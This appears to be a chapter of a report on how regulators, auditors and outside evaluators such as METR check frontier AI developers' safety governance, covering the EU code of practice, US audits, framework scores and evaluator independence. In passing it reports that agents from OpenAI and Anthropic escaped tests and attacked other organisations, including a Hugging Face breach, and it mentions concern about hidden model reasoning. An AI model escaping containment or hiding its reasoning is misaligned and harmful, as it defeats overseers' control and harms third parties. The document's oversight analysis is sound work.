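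Independence removes only one source of error, and a safety team with no stake in the launch can still miss a danger or block a useful model over a harmless oddity. An AI company could test its safety team's judgement by asking it to predict events that are more common than disasters. Before a launch, the team might give a 70% chance that users will get around a particular filter within a month. After fifty such predictions, managers could see whether things the team called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A good record wouldn't prove that the team can foresee a catastrophe, but it would make ignoring the team's warnings harder to justify.

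## What can outsiders require and check?

A developer's managers can check whether their safety team's predictions come true, but outsiders usually can't unless a law entitles them to the company's records or the company gives them access. The European Union has rules on how developers should organise their safety work, Illinois and the White House have turned to audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access.

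### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that gives companies one way to meet these duties.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies.

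The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on how a company governs its safety work. Signatories must decide who oversees the risks from their models, who manages them, who monitors that management, and who assures the board that the whole system works.

The chapter describes one arrangement that normally counts as compliance. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, who can't also run research or products, monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the arrangement is adequate.

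The rule about the monitoring executive is stricter than some companies' practice. When Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, he was also its chief science officer, and OpenAI now has a vice president of research and safety. Neither executive could do the monitoring under this arrangement. Both companies could still comply with the code by giving the monitoring to someone else or satisfying the Commission in another way.

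The chapter requires a company's leaders to ensure that the people with these jobs get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Listing computing power is useful because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did not get enough of it. But the chapter sets no minimums, so a company with 15 safety staff and one with 200 could each call its number appropriate, and the Commission would have to argue over what "appropriate" means.

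Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the chapter's examples, staff can challenge decisions about risk, their incentives don't reward recklessness, managers act on internal reports, and staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A company that relied on the survey example would need a good result as well as a hotline. But these are only examples, so a company with a bad result could point to different ones.

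The chapter's rules on launches come closest to governing the authority of safety staff. A signatory may develop, use or release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. These rules bind the company but don't give its safety staff a veto, and the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

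Signatories do have to explain their decisions about risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. By the time a model goes on the market, the company normally gives the office an unredacted report on why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also record its key decisions about risk and show those records to the office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask whether OpenAI's chief executive had overruled the company's Safety Advisory Group.

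### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them and depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and that Anthropic had met with it four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access.

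The Commission gained its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to correct problems and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also mentions model recalls. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. Interviews could help a great deal in judging a safety culture, because a tester can describe a dispute that nobody wrote down.

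EU fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine under California's SB 53 at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and say it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Developers must answer such requests, and if the information isn't good enough, the office can evaluate the model.

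In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first real test of the EU's AI rules.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't cover testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a company could run a dangerously careless test and stay outside the Act until something went wrong. The code covers development as well as release, but it is a way of complying with the Act, so a court that read the Act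 narrowly could leave the code's promises about development with little force.

Bloomberg reported in December 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office also needs enough people to read what it receives. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that no one there had the job of following developments at the frontier. In the summer of 2026, the office was adding 38 people across all of its work.

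### Illinois and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit doesn't dictate how many safety staff a company has or give any of them a veto. How much it reveals depends on what the auditor has to examine. In its May 2025 safety framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues note that the framework limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that limit could confirm that the right people had signed a report on a model's safeguards, but wouldn't have to check whether the safeguards worked.

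The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Meta signed this accord but stayed out of the EU's code. The board committee is the part most relevant to authority, provided it can stop a launch. OpenAI already had a committee with that power, so OpenAI's promise adds little.

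| Instrument | Number of safety staff | Who can stop a launch | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | "Appropriate" resources, with no minimum | The company must stop if it finds the risks unacceptable, but safety staff get no veto | Reports to the AI Office, which can demand more |
| California's SB 53 | No minimum | Whoever the company's own framework names | The published framework |
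| Illinois's SB 315 | An audit sets no number | An audit grants no veto | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | None of its three elements sets a number | Possibly the board committee | Possibly the outside auditor's findings |

These instruments mostly require a company to write down who is responsible and let someone else read it. The EU's code goes furthest because the AI Office can ask for more information than the company chose to write down. None of them would have forced OpenAI to keep a certain number of alignment researchers or to give its advisory group final authority.

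### Scores for written frameworks

Outsiders without legal powers can still compare what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues did this most thoroughly in their December 2025 assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Their 65 criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covered the point. A promise that "we will" do something earned more than a statement that "we may". One researcher scored the first three subjects, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

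Each subject counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%, the highest overall score. OpenAI came next with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, which means that much of the weakness has known solutions. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because AI companies have not adopted board risk committees and internal audits, which other industries worked out long ago.

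Risk culture was one of the weakest areas, with eight of the twelve companies scoring 10% or less. Nvidia did best with 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security, which is useful but is little evidence of what happens when a tester wants to delay a launch.

Scores for speaking up varied much more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each received 90%. Anthropic had promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the officer in charge. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, while OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no promise not to retaliate. The paper puts eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less here too, but that must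 be a slip, since these five all scored higher.

xAI shows why such scores need care. It scored 50% on risk culture, for a statement that it might survey its employees about important developments in AI, and 75% on speaking up. These scores can't help to settle former employees' complaints about safety at xAI, because they would be the same whether or not the company kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without a model card, a published description of the model, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

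The researchers' ties also matter a little, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind each score so that readers can check it.

The scores are most useful for showing how one company's promises change. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named three councils that might approve a safety case. The next version replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and the company lost points for the change. Over the same year, xAI changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may". DeepMind's councils may still work exactly as before, but outsiders now have less to hold the company to.

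### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which rates developers on much more than their safety frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss has 33 indicators in six areas. Ratings like this also cover areas such as safety research and model cards, so a company can lose marks for a missing model card that wouldn't affect its framework score.

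The wider evidence changes the results. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, as does AI Lab Watch, another rating, which gave them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. A one-point gap means little when the scoring involves so much judgement. But the difference between Meta's 21% there and its 5% from AI Lab Watch is a reason not to quote any single rating as a measure of how safe a company is.

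Broad ratings favor large companies, which publish more research and longer reports than small ones and so give raters more to reward. Stelling and colleagues dropped such documents from their assessment partly for this reason. A research paper also describes something a company did once and may not have repeated. More fundamentally, the index, like the framework scores, depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. It can't show that a tester has stopped raising objections because managers always ignored them.

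### How to audit a culture

An auditor with access could look for that tester. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, examining the whole company as well as its models. Because a company's culture changes more slowly than its software, the experts would review the culture in depth periodically and after events such as a serious incident. Automated tools would continuously monitor the parts that change faster.

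Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice in AI, the auditor relies largely on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on the company's word and considers risks across the organisation. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do the work that the top two levels require. A serious audit of culture needs at least the second level, since a company with a culture problem may not know about it or want to admit it.

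Decision records are a good place to start if the auditor chooses which ones to read. Suppose a company made 100 launches last year and managers overruled a safety objection in 10 of them. If the company picks five launches to show the auditor, it can easily find five without a dispute. If the auditor picks 20 at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one involved an overruled objection.

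The auditor could then interview the tester who objected, the product manager and the executive who decided, each in private and before showing them the record. If the record lists the tester's concerns as "resolved" but the tester remembers giving up after the third meeting, the auditor has learned something the record leaves out. Privacy matters because people are more careful in front of their employer, as some Boeing employees may have been after the company's lawyers briefed them.

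Interviews reach only a few people, so the auditor also needs an anonymous survey of the kind in the EU's code. The auditor, not the company, should run the survey and report results only for groups large enough that nobody can work out who said what. The response rate matters as much as the answers. If 60% of staff reply and 80% of those feel able to raise concerns, the share for the whole company could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the people who didn't reply. Frightened staff have good reason not to reply, so the true figure may well be near the bottom of that range.

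All this takes time and needs the company's cooperation, and the company can dispute the resulting judgement more easily than it could a failed bolt test. But an auditor who finds that the records, interviews and survey agree has much better evidence than someone who has read only the framework.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has come closest to this kind of access, although its work has focused more on models and incidents than on culture. Its investigation of the Hugging Face breach began with an argument about how much METR could see. The Wall Street Journal reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

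Even so, METR told the public roughly how many agents had taken part in the attack, so an outsider with partial access can discover important things. But nobody outside OpenAI can judge what METR would have found with full access.

Anthropic announced a wider arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees would get company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. UA.News reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

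The following week OpenAI disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could do | What the company withheld or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | Examine how OpenAI's agents behaved | OpenAI limited the inquiry and guarded its intellectual property |
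| METR at Anthropic | Work with access similar to a risk assessor's, and publish without approval | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Publication needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Assess safety systems in a pilot | Some findings, which OpenAI redacted |

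The terms at Anthropic are better than anything in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, where all twelve companies received 0% on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. The terms also improved during the negotiations. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

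Model architecture is the most important exclusion on Anthropic's list. The company told The Wall Street Journal that such information has a high risk of leaking. That concern is fair, because architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets. But the hidden reasoning that worried the researchers OpenAI fired also depends on architecture. METR could study how readable a model's written reasoning is, but might not learn that a company was planning a design that would eliminate it.

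A regulator has an advantage over an invited evaluator here. Under the EU's code, signatories must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for the AI Office. Their reports must also include information that affects whether safeguards work, such as a chain of thought having become harder for people to read. The AI Office could therefore learn about such a change even if METR couldn't, though perhaps only shortly before the model went on the market.

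### Can evaluators be independent?

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has roughly 5,400 employees, or about 900 for each of METR's six evaluators, so METR will have to choose carefully what to read.

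A bigger difference is that a bank can't decline its examiners or pick friendlier ones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. METR needs access to do its work, and it knows that a company that dislikes its reports may not invite it back. This can affect how an evaluator words a finding even if no one makes a threat. The pressure is probably weaker for METR than for a less famous group, because a developer that dropped METR after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide.

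The evaluators and the companies also draw on the same small group of people. Ryan Greenblatt went from Redwood Research to METR after helping with its inquiry into OpenAI. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and now promotes outside audits. The experts behind the EU's safety chapter praised Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and wanted the AI Office to learn from it. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where to look for problems and which answers are evasive. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient with the company, and one who used to work there may be assessing friends' work.

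Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. In a small field, these would reduce the available expertise. If 200 people in the world could do this work and 30 of them changed sides each year, a one-year wait would keep about 15% of the experts out of the field at any time. A shorter wait, or a rule that new evaluators can't examine their former employer, would lose less expertise. Brundage and colleagues also call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

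A government could go further by choosing the evaluator itself, as it does with bank examiners. Until one does, outsiders have to judge an evaluator's independence mainly from what it publishes. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A published list of what evaluators asked for and didn't get would help most, because a report with few criticisms means much less if the company refused half of the evaluator's requests.
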